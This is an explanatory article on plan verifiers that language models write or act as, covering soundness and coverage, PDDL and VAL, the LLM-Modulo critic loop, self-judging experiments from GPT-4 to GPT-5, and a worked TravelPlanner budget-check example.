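# Plan verifiers written by language models, and how far they can be trusted

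## What a plan verifier is and how a language model can supply one

A plan verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a plan. The plan may be a sequence of actions, such as the moves of a delivery truck, or a schedule, such as a travel itinerary, and it should reach a goal within given constraints. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes such plans, have written verifiers by hand for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write plans too, and since 2023 researchers have asked them to write the rules for checking plans.

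A *generated verifier* is a plan verifier that a language model writes as code, logic or a formal description of actions, and that then runs without the model. In *direct judging*, the model instead reads each plan and gives the verdict itself. A person can read and test a generated verifier before anyone relies on it, but with direct judging there are only past verdicts to examine.

### One plan, three requirements

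Suppose a traveller wants a weekend at the coast. The trip must cost at most $500, the stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights, and the traveller must be home by 20:00 on Sunday. A language model proposes an $80 train on Friday, two nights at $150 each, and an $80 train back that arrives at 19:10 on Sunday.

A verifier for this request needs only a few lines of code. It adds 80, 300 and 80 and compares the total, 460, with the limit of 500. It then compares 19:10 with 20:00. Both checks pass, but the verifier rejects the plan because two nights is less than the hotel's minimum of three. If the program also reports the reason, it is a *critic*, a verifier whose output identifies what the planner should change.

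The three requirements together are the *specification*, and a verifier is right or wrong only relative to it. If the traveller needs a step-free room but never mentioned it, even a perfect verifier will accept a plan with a room they can't use.

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a bad plan. Code that omits the return fare is unsound, because it counts a $560 trip as $480 and accepts it, a *false acceptance*. A verifier is *complete* if it never rejects a good plan. Code that counts a Friday-to-Sunday stay as three nights would price the stay at $450 and the trip at $610, and would reject the plan even at a hotel with no minimum stay, a *false rejection*. The same bug can also cause a false acceptance, because with a cheaper room a two-night stay would pass the three-night rule.

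*Coverage* is the share of the real requirements that a set of verifiers checks at all. If someone writes the cost check and the nights check but no arrival check, both programs may be correct, but together they will still accept a plan with a train that arrives at midnight. The pair is unsound against the full specification, and testing each check separately will not reveal the gap.

A verifier's error rate is clear only if the report says what it is a share of. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad plans that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good plans that it rejects. Suppose both rates are 10%. If a planner produces 20 good plans and 80 bad ones, the verifier accepts 18 good plans and 8 bad ones, so 31% of the accepted plans are bad. If the planner instead produces 80 good plans and 20 bad ones, the verifier accepts 72 good plans and 2 bad ones,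 so under 3% of the accepted plans are bad. How far to trust an accepted plan therefore depends on the quality of the planner as well as the verifier's error rates.

The word "complete" can mislead in this literature because it has other meanings besides the one above. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) pair a language model with "a complete set of sound verifiers", meaning that the verifiers together check every requirement. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) call a planner complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a test that accepts every good plan is no help if the planner never proposes one. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of verification schemes for language models,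 similarly notes that common checks such as substitution and sampling can confirm that a proposed answer holds but cannot prove that there is no other.

### Checking actions: PDDL and VAL

The trip verifier mostly compares numbers. Other plans fail because a step can't be carried out when the plan reaches it. To detect this, a verifier needs an *action model*, a formal description of what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what the action changes (its effects). The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file describes the actions and the kinds of objects, and a task file adds the particular objects, the starting situation and the goal.

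*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual semantics. A state is a set of facts that are true. An action is applicable if all its preconditions are in that set, and applying it removes some facts and adds others. In the logistics example that Corrêa and colleagues use, a truck and a package are in Paris and the package must reach London. Driving requires the truck to be in the departure city and the two cities to be connected. Afterwards the truck is in the new city and no longer in the old one. The plan "load, drive, unload" works, but "drive, load, unload" fails at its second step because the truck is then in London and the package is still in Paris.

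*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a plan as valid if, starting from state s₀, each action aₜ is applicable in the state sₜ₋₁ left by the earlier actions, and the last state satisfies the goal. VAL, a plan verifier written by human programmers, runs this simulation and reports the first failing step with its unmet preconditions. Most of the errors it caught in the study were inapplicable actions. The study tested four older models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, chosen because they lack training for long reasoning. When these models had to write a complete plan in advance for a solvable task, 89% of the failed plans contained an inapplicable action. Far fewer ran to the end but missed the goal.

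VAL's result is only as reliable as the PDDL file. If the domain file omits that a truck needs fuel, VAL will accept a plan in which the truck runs out of fuel. Pereira and colleagues warn that their own guarantees likewise apply only to the model, not to the world it describes.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

A verifier only checks plans, so something else has to produce them. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model guesses plans and a bank of external critics, acting as verifiers, accepts them or sends them back to the model.

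Gundawar and colleagues, from the same group at Arizona State University, ran the loop on four scheduling tasks. A prompt gives the model the request, the relevant data and an example of the required output format. The model returns a plan, and a format critic checks that a program can parse it. If not, the error goes straight back to the model. Otherwise, the constraint critics check the plan, each covering something like flight connections or lengths of stay. The meta controller combines any errors they find with the original request and the rejected plan in a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every critic approves the plan or after ten rounds. In one case, the request was for three days in Myrtle Beach on $1,400, and the critics reported that the plan broke the chosen room's minimum stay and that breakfast on the third day was not in the supplied data.

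The gains were large for the models of the time. GPT-4o went from solving 8.3% of requests to 23.9% on a travel-planning benchmark, and from 56.1% to 83.3% in calendar scheduling. In calendar scheduling with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, feedback that named one fault worked about as well as feedback that listed them all, and consistently better than just "try again".

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which check correctness, from soft critics, which judge style and may be language models. The system's soundness comes entirely from the hard critics. The loop guarantees only that a returned plan has passed every hard critic. If those critics are sound, the plan violates nothing they check, but it may still violate requirements that no critic checks. Whether the loop finds a plan at all depends on the model's ability to propose one.

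In their main experiments, Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics, so "correct" there means correct by the benchmark's definition. The calendar benchmark's checker, which people had written, needed a repair because it compared every proposal with a single right answer. Some problems had several valid meeting times, so the checker would have rejected good plans.

Retrying also magnifies unsoundness, so a critic that seems tolerable on single plans can be unreliable in a loop. If a planner produces only bad plans for some request, and the critic has an independent 10% chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real proposals are not independent, because feedback steers them, possibly towards good plans and possibly towards flaws the critic overlooks.

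### Asking the model for the critics

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the language model can also do much of the work of supplying the critics, using its approximate knowledge of the domain. It can list the critics that a type of plan needs. It can also write procedural critics as code, and Gundawar and colleagues report some success with this for travel plans. For verifiers like VAL, which need an action model, it can draft the actions with their preconditions and effects.

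People are involved at two points. A domain expert reviews and corrects the extracted model once per domain, and an end user fills gaps in the request once per problem. Nobody steers the language model from one attempt to the next, because that would take too much of people's time and invite the Clever Hans effect, in which a person who knows the answer steers the model to it without noticing. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Reviewing the extracted model only once per domain saves time, but an error that the expert misses will affect every later plan in the domain.

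There is reason to expect a language model to state rules better than it applies them. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, splits planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist, what they require and change, and what the standard recipes are. The second is assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other, as they would if a cheap hotel were so far out that the traveller missed the train home. The web contains plenty of planning knowledge, and a model trained on it can reproduce that knowledge. Assembling a plan takes search and inference about the particular case, which Kambhampati thought language models did not do. He expected the same weakness in judging plans, and pointed to tests in which GPT-4 both accepted invalid plans and rejected valid ones. Writing a verifier draws mainly on planning knowledge,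 and an ordinary computer then applies the rules.

He and his colleagues offered evidence mostly about the weak half. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems when they were described plainly, but only 1 of 600 when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names. Renaming them makes no difference to a conventional planner. They concluded that GPT-4 was retrieving familiar plans rather than constructing plans.

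That does not establish that its statements of rules are reliable, and Kambhampati did not claim that they are. In his tutorial slides, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), he credits the models with high recall but "questionable precision". For a model used as a critic, this would mean that it names most of the requirements that matter but also writes some rules that are wrong or superfluous. One measurement in the slides supports this contrast only weakly, because its two figures are close. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, caught 69% of the undesirable behaviours in robot videos, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Writing a correct check also takes more than knowing the rule, since a programmer who knows what a minimum stay is can still count days as nights.

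### How well language models plan now

Kambhampati's group first argued in 2022, from tests of GPT-3, that language models cannot plan. The group repeated the claim in 2024, citing its 2023 tests, in which the best model, GPT-4, produced executable plans that reached the goal about 12% of the time. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (October 2024), from the same group, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 generated plans much better than any earlier model, but still paired it with a sound verifier to guarantee that accepted plans were correct.

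The claim is no longer true of frontier models. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, gave the models the PDDL files and no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. In a second version of each task, they replaced all the names with random strings. The comparison included the conventional planners Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, and LAMA, a common baseline. Each planner had 30 minutes per task.

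| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column is relevant to Kambhampati's argument. Renaming nearly eliminated GPT-4's performance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved just 14 fewer tasks. Gemini sometimes recognised a disguised domain from its structure, but in the four domains where it never did, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total. Retrieval of familiar plans does not explain this small drop well.

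Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, add that planning may not be a single ability. They found that open models of up to 27 billion parameters got better at judging single actions and their results with size and longer reasoning, but hardly improved at judging which situations are reachable at all. This may not hold for frontier models, which they did not test.

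Plans from language models still need verifying as the models get better at planning, but the reasons for having a model write the verifier change. Gemini 3.1 Pro still left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, and nothing in a language model's design ensures that a plan it returns is valid. In October 2026, Pereira and colleagues described recent models as competitive with classical planners but wrote that the models' plans still require external validation. Better planning does weaken the argument that models should write verifiers because they state rules better than they apply them. If a model does both nearly as well, the reason to have it write a verifier is that the verifier is fixed, takes little compute to run and can be inspected.

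### Correctness, coverage, independence

Whether to trust a particular generated verifier depends on three questions. The first is whether it is correct, meaning sound and complete for the requirements it is supposed to check. There is reason to doubt this by default. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. A PDDL file can parse without error and still describe the wrong planning problem. The review gives most of its main findings the lowest grade of certainty, so the exact figures may change.

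Checking whether a verifier covers the requirements takes a list of requirements from a source other than the verifier. Formal proof does not remove this need. *Grading the Graders* notes that in one of the strictest schemes it surveys, software checks every step of a proof, but the language model still supplies the statements to prove and the cases they include.

A verifier is independent of the plans it checks if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose a model plans a two-night trip and mistakes the hotel's nightly price for the price of the whole stay. When asked for a cost check, it writes code that adds the price only once, so the verifier accepts a plan that leaves out the cost of the second night. A verifier like this could accept 5% of the bad plans written by other people and half of the bad plans written by the model that wrote it. A test on other people's plans would measure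 only the 5% rate.

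## Asking the model to judge plans directly

Writing a verifier is worthwhile only if it improves on direct judging. That was easy in 2023 and 2024, because GPT-4 judged plans badly, but it is much harder now. In most of the direct-judging experiments below, the same model proposes the plans and judges them.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 propose and judge answers to four kinds of problem, with 100 instances of each. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. The planning problems came from Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking domain, and Mystery Blocksworld, its version with misleading names. An ordinary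 program can check any answer to all four kinds of problem, and the study used VAL for the two planning domains.

In each round of the loop, GPT-4 gave an answer and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. If it judged the answer correct, the loop stopped. Otherwise, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier answers and criticisms. The loop also stopped after 15 rounds, returning the latest answer. For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with a sound verifier as the judge. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

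| Problem | One try | GPT-4 judging | Sound verifier, pass or fail only | Sound verifier, naming the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% |

In three of the four domains, GPT-4 did worse when it judged its own answers than when it returned its first answer. Blocksworld was the exception, but even there GPT-4 did better with a sound verifier than with its own judgments.

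Most of the benefit of a sound verifier came from allowing GPT-4 extra guesses, because the verifier could reject the wrong ones. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times, without giving it criticism or showing it its earlier attempts, and let the sound verifier pick out a correct answer. This solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the colourings and 68% of the Blocksworld problems. Extra guesses barely helped without a verifier. Taking the most common of 15 answers solved 6%, 14% and 42% respectively.

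Stechly and colleagues then tested GPT-4's verdicts outside the loop. The answers it judged included correct ones, ones with a deliberate fault, random ones and some that GPT-4 had proposed.

| Problem | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
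| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

The error rates in the Blocksworld row may be too low. The row's errors add up to 88 in 500 verdicts, but the paper also reports that only 359 of the 500 were right, which implies 141 errors.

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every colouring, usually for an invented reason. In 72 of 100 correct colourings, it claimed that two points of the same colour were connected when they weren't. Its low false acceptance rate here doesn't show good judgement, since a judge that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

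### The share of accepted answers that are right

Someone who uses such a system sees only the accepted answers, so what matters to them is how many of those are right. Let p be the chance that a proposal is right, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. A fraction p of the proposals are right, and the judge accepts 1 − r of those, so right and accepted proposals make up p(1 − r) of the total. In the same way, wrong and accepted proposals make up (1 − p)a. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

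p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

In Game of 24, p, the share of proposals that are right, is 5%. Out of 1,000 proposals, GPT-4 accepts about 40 of the 50 right ones and about 99 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 29% of the accepted answers are right. In Blocksworld, p is 40%. Out of 1,000 plans, GPT-4 accepts 338 of the 400 right ones and 111 of the 600 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted plans are right.

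When the planner is weak, false acceptances lower the share of accepted answers that are correct more than false rejections do. In Game of 24, that share was 29% with GPT-4 as the verifier. It would have risen to 34% if GPT-4 had never rejected a correct answer, and to 45% if it had made half as many false acceptances.

A judge is worth consulting only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (1 − r > a). Otherwise, the share of accepted answers that are right is no higher than p. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of right answers and 6.5% of wrong ones. By the formula, only 11% of the colourings it accepted would be right, compared with 16% of its first tries, so its approval was weak evidence that a colouring was wrong.

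The formula holds exactly for a single round of judging. It also describes a loop that retries until the judge accepts a proposal, but only if the tries are independent, meaning that the chance p of a proposal being right and the judge's error rates stay the same whatever the problem and whatever came before. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same quantity, called precision, to predict how much a solver gains from a judge. In tests of real retrying with 144 pairs of solver and judge, the prediction tracked the measured gains, more closely with ten tries than with three. The solvers started afresh each time, without seeing earlier criticism, and none of the nine benchmarks was a planning task.

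### Why the measured loop did worse

GPT-4's loop did much worse than the formula predicts. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports GPT-4's verdict on the final plan for each of 100 problems in an earlier run of the Blocksworld experiment. GPT-4 accepted 92 of these plans, and 54 of those were valid according to VAL, which is 59% compared with the formula's 75%. The gap is wider in Game of 24, where fifteen independent tries at the measured error rates would have solved about 26% of the problems, but the loop solved 3%.

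One reason is that a model detects its own mistakes less reliably than artificial ones. GPT-4 rejected all 100 random Blocksworld plans in the test, which lowered its average false acceptance rate. It accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had proposed itself (38%) and 53 of its 55 valid ones. With these rates, the formula gives 63%, close to the 59% that Valmeekam and colleagues measured. The Game of 24 results show the same pattern. If all the altered and random expressions in that test were wrong, the paper's counts imply that GPT-4 accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong answers (35%). The predicted share then drops from 29% to 11%.

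Valmeekam and colleagues reported a still higher false acceptance rate of 84% (38 of 45 bad plans). This rate isn't comparable with the others because their loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. The final plans were therefore mostly ones it had accepted, and the bad plans it rejected along the way weren't counted.

Problems also differ in difficulty, which reduces the accuracy of a retry loop more than that of a single round of judging. Suppose a planner has an 80% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest, for an average of 40%. With GPT-4's Blocksworld error rates, 75% of the plans accepted in a single round are still right. But if the planner retries until the judge accepts a plan, every problem it can't solve ends with a wrong plan, and only about 47% of accepted plans are right. Real Blocksworld problems clearly vary in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a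 40% chance on every one, 15 fresh tries with a sound verifier would have solved practically all of them instead of 68%.

Finally, the tries were not independent, because each new prompt included GPT-4's criticism of the previous answer, and that criticism was often wrong. GPT-4 flagged 25 of the 40 Blocksworld plans it had written that contained an impossible step, but it never correctly identified both the first failing step and that step's unmet precondition. In graph colouring, the loop discarded correct answers. GPT-4 coloured 16 graphs correctly on the first try, but only two were correct at the end.

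Stechly and colleagues tried asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. In Game of 24, false acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%, and the loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%. The judge's replies were 17 times as long. In Blocksworld, false acceptances fell to 7.6%, but false rejections rose to 23.9% and the loop solved 53% of the problems, slightly fewer than before. In graph colouring, it solved none. Checking the short sum in a Game of 24 answer is easier than working through a graph's connections or tracking where every block is.

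### Checking one action at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind later got much better results by telling the model how to check a plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues published the study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, in December 2025 but used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their loop resembles the one above. The model proposes a plan, judges it, and tries again with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

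The difference is in the judging prompt, which contains the PDDL domain definition and tells the model to do three things for each action in the plan: look up its preconditions, check whether they hold, then apply the action and write out the resulting state. The model may not skip a step, and it must end by stating that the plan is correct, is wrong, or does not reach the goal. In effect, the model carries out in words the simulation that VAL performs in code. The researchers used VAL to score the final plans and, in a comparison run, to give the feedback.

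| Problem | One try | Self-judging | VAL judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (a robot moving between locked rooms) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder tasks | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

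Taking a majority vote over five judgements of each plan raised the result for 3–5 blocks to 89.3%, about two percentage points short of VAL. GPT-4o also improved on the same problems, from 42.8% to 64.2%, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 68% to 89.5%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld.

Stechly and colleagues may still have measured correctly, since Bohnet and colleagues used newer models and put 16 worked examples in the planning prompt rather than one. The judging prompt also made a large difference when they varied it on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, keeping the model fixed. With the full instructions and no worked examples of judging, the loop raised the success rate from 55.7% to 79.5%. The rate reached 74.4% without the domain definition, and 64.0% when the three numbered instructions were removed too. When the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan by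 reasoning step by step, the rate rose from 56.1% to 57.5%, which fits GPT-4's failure to benefit from a similar request in Blocksworld.

The loop with the weakest prompt also stopped sooner, after 3.4 model calls per problem instead of 6.1, as expected from a judge that readily accepts bad plans. Even with the better prompts, most mistakes were false acceptances, and the model seldom rejected a valid plan.

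Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in October 2026 with models of about the same age. They had agents act one step at a time in a simulated environment, where an impossible action ended the episode. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. Impossible actions still ended 66% of the episodes on solvable tasks, against 67% without the reviewer. The share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejection used up part of the agent's budget. GPT-4o had gained 21 points from judging its own plans in Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld test, but here it dropped from 40% to 35%.

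The most likely explanation is the information available to each judge. Bohnet and colleagues' judge had the rules and the starting state in its prompt and wrote out every later state. The reviewer in the agent experiment saw only the agent's history and could not inspect the environment. The agents rarely inspected it either, with under 7% of the actions in that version following a fresh query of the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a sound validator that intercepts impossible actions before they happen.

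### How well newer models judge

Direct judging is now nearly perfect on short plans with clear rules. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models to label plans from PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2023, as valid or invalid. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with one false acceptance and one false rejection in about 490 plans. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time, and most of its errors were false rejections. It rejected 32% of the valid plans, but 97% of the plans it accepted were valid.

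In 2026, Huang and colleagues set the harder task of naming the first step at which a plan fails. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones, got 93.1% of 130 questions right when it reasoned step by step. The leading models may well do better.

By the formula, with a false acceptance rate of 0.5% and a false rejection rate of 0.4%, about 99% of accepted plans are right if the planner succeeds 40% of the time, and about 91% if it succeeds only 5% of the time. But GPT-5 can't have written the PlanBench plans, because they are older than the model. If it accepted 5% of its own bad plans instead of 0.5%, only about half of the accepted plans would be right at the 5% success rate.

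Nobody in these studies measured that rate for GPT-5, but there is some reason to worry about it. Lu and colleagues compared 21 open models that had been trained further after the basic stage, and found that the better problem solvers tended to accept their own wrong answers more often. Models also gained less from judging their own answers than from having a different model judge them. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate judging step to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

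Language model judges may also be less reliable on long plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models can now produce valid plans of several hundred steps, far longer than the Blocksworld plans in most judging tests. A judge that misread one step in a thousand would check a 300-step plan without error only 74% of the time, whereas VAL applies the same rules at every step.

### What a written verifier still offers

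A model that judges plans well may do worse when it has to write a verifier. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program for each question instead of reasoning about it, its score on finding the first invalid step fell from 93.1% to 55.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to written verifiers, because each program had to map out the possible states of the problem, but checking a plan requires only the states it passes through. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for another program to check. This was 95.9% accurate, excluding the 6.9% of cases without a usable result.

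In both experiments the model wrote something new for every question or plan, so nobody could review its output once and then rely on it. A person can do that with a verifier for a whole domain, for example by reading the trip verifier's cost check to see whether it includes the return fare. A model that judges plans directly may explain its verdict, but the explanation applies only to that plan and may not match how the model reached the verdict.

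Testing a program also establishes more than testing a direct judge. If the program accepts a trip that costs exactly $500 in a test, it will accept that trip every time, and a reader of the code can see that the same comparison applies to every other total. A test of a direct judge gives an estimated error rate that holds only for plans like those in the test, and repeating the same test may give a different answer. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) therefore had GPT-5-mini judge one set of GPT-5.4's results three times to measure the judge's uncertainty.

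Consistency has a drawback, though, because a faulty program gives the same wrong verdict every time it checks the same plan. Voting can correct a direct judge's random errors, which is how five votes helped Bohnet and colleagues.

A fault in a program needs correcting only once. If the trip verifier counts Friday to Sunday as three nights, a programmer can change one line, rerun the old tests, and get the right count for every later trip. People can also improve a judging prompt, and the gains Bohnet and colleagues achieved show how much that can help. But a new prompt can change any verdict, so someone has to measure the error rates again.

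Across all eight kinds of question in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, only 325 of 1,040 programs mapped out the states correctly, but all 325 gave the right answer. The mistakes came from writing the rules down, so anyone checking a written verifier should focus on its rules, which can be done before the program judges any plans.

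## Travel planning: budget and other checks written by GPT-4

TravelPlanner, a set of requests for trips within the United States, was the first planning benchmark for which researchers had a language model write the critics. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write them in the spring of 2024 and found that the code typically needed only small repairs to match the benchmark's own. Members of the same group repeated the claim in November 2024, in the study of four scheduling tasks described earlier. Neither paper gives an error rate for the generated code, but both print the prompt for the budget check, and the benchmark's scoring code is public, so readers can compare the instructions the model received with what its code had to check.

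### Thirteen rules for a trip

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests, each with a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget. Trips last three, five or seven days. For each day, the planner has to choose transport, meals, attractions and a place to stay from a fixed database of about four million entries, nearly all of them flights. Easy requests are for one traveller and set only a budget. Medium requests are for two to eight people and add one requirement, and hard requests add three. The validation set has 180 requests, 60 at each level, and the test set has 1,000.

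Five of the rules are hard constraints, which come from the request: the budget, the room type, the house rules (a traveller with a dog needs a room that allows pets), the cuisines and the mode of transport. The other eight are commonsense constraints, which apply even though no request mentions them. Everything in the plan must exist in the database, and nothing essential may be missing. Each day's activities must be in that day's city, and the route between cities must make sense. Restaurants and attractions may not repeat, the traveller may not both fly and drive their own car, and each stay must meet the room's minimum number of nights. A plan passes only if it satisfies every rule that applies.

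Twenty graduate students wrote a plan for each request, and Xie and colleagues kept a plan only if it met all the constraints in their evaluation script. The 100% human score that later papers cite is a result of this filtering. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because the original budgets might have been too generous. This makes the benchmark sensitive to small pricing errors, since many affordable plans will cost nearly the full budget.

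Gundawar and colleagues used the easier of the benchmark's two modes, in which the prompt already contains the relevant flights, rooms and restaurants. In early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4% of requests in this mode and 0.6% in the other, where it had to look everything up.

### The prompt for the budget check

The prompt describes a plan as a list with one entry per day. Each entry holds the day number, the number of people and the current city, followed by text fields for transport, breakfast, attractions, lunch, dinner and accommodation. The model can use a function that returns the cost of travelling between two cities by a given mode, and four tables covering restaurants, attractions, accommodation and flights. The accommodation table's columns include price, room type, house rules, minimum nights and maximum occupancy.

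The researchers asked GPT-4 to write a function called `get_total_cost` that returns the total cost as a number. They told it to include transport, the three meals and accommodation, and to account for the number of people. They also told it, "Do not assume any other details." They left the comparison with the budget to other code.

People had already decided that a trip needs a cost check and which expenses to include. The prompt named meals, so the model was unlikely to omit them. It still had to extract flight numbers and city names from free text, look up the right prices, and multiply each by the right quantity.

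Gundawar and colleagues got eight critics from prompts of this kind. Four check the hard constraints on room type, cuisines, budget and transportation. The other four check that the information is complete, the restaurants are diverse, the attractions are diverse and the itinerary is valid.

### How the researchers judged the code

They compared each generated critic with the benchmark's existing one. In the May paper, they write that the generated critics "typically" needed only minimal changes to work as well as the originals, such as correcting syntax or the way the code calls a function. Gundawar and colleagues make the same claim in November without the word "typically".

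The appendices add the prompt, but not the code that GPT-4-Turbo wrote or a list of the repairs. They also don't give the number of plans, if any, that the researchers ran through both versions. There are no false acceptance or false rejection rates from before or after the repairs. The claim is plausible, since adding up a trip's cost is a short programming task, but it amounts to an expert's opinion of code that the reader can't see.

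The experts could also form this opinion only because they had an existing checker to compare against. As the researchers point out, a compiler detects syntax errors, so someone without a checker could make those repairs too, but a wrong price rule produces no error message. Both of the papers' examples are syntax repairs, but they are introduced with "such as", so other repairs may have changed a rule. If any did, a user in a new domain would have been left with the faulty rule.

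Repeating the experiment on TravelPlanner with a current model wouldn't settle the question either, because the scoring code has been on the web for a long time and the model could reproduce its rules from memory.

### Three travellers, rooms for two

Suppose three people fly somewhere for two nights. Their flights cost $900 and their meals $420. A room costs $200 a night and sleeps two, so they need two rooms, which cost $800 for the stay. The trip costs $2,120. A programmer in a hurry could price the rooms in two other ways.

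| How the checker prices rooms | Rooms | Total | Verdict at a budget of $1,900 | Verdict at a budget of $2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough rooms for everyone | $800 | $2,120 | Reject | Accept |
| One room for the whole group | $400 | $1,720 | Accept (wrong) | Accept |
| Full room price for each person | $1,200 | $2,520 | Reject | Reject (wrong) |

A group of n travellers in rooms that sleep m needs n/m rooms, rounded up. The one-room checker is correct when the group fits in one room, and the per-person checker is correct when there is only one traveller or every room sleeps one. All three checkers therefore agree on TravelPlanner's easy requests, which are for one traveller and make up a third of the validation set. They also agree about this trip if the budget is under $1,720 or at least $2,520. A test on plans that are mostly far too expensive, or mostly for one person, could show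 near-perfect agreement with the benchmark and miss both bugs.

TravelPlanner's code rounds up, as in the first row. It does the same for cars, charging for one car per five people if the travellers drive themselves and one taxi per four people if they don't. For example, six people who drive themselves on a $100 leg pay $200.

GPT-4-Turbo could infer the room rule from the maximum occupancy column without being instructed to. It could not infer the car rule, because the prompt omits how many people fit in a car, and the cost function takes two cities and a mode of travel but no group size. The instruction not to assume other details also discourages a sensible guess. If the finished critic matched the benchmark for large groups in cars, either GPT-4-Turbo guessed both capacities or a person added them.

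A more serious problem is where the checker gets the group size. TravelPlanner's code takes it from the request, but the prompt includes it only as a field of the plan, which the planning model fills in. If the planner wrote 1 in that field instead of 3, a checker that used it would count one $300 flight, $140 of meals and one room, and would price the $2,120 trip at $840. A programmer could fix this in one line by passing in the number from the request, but comparing the two programs on plans with the right number in the field would not reveal the fault.

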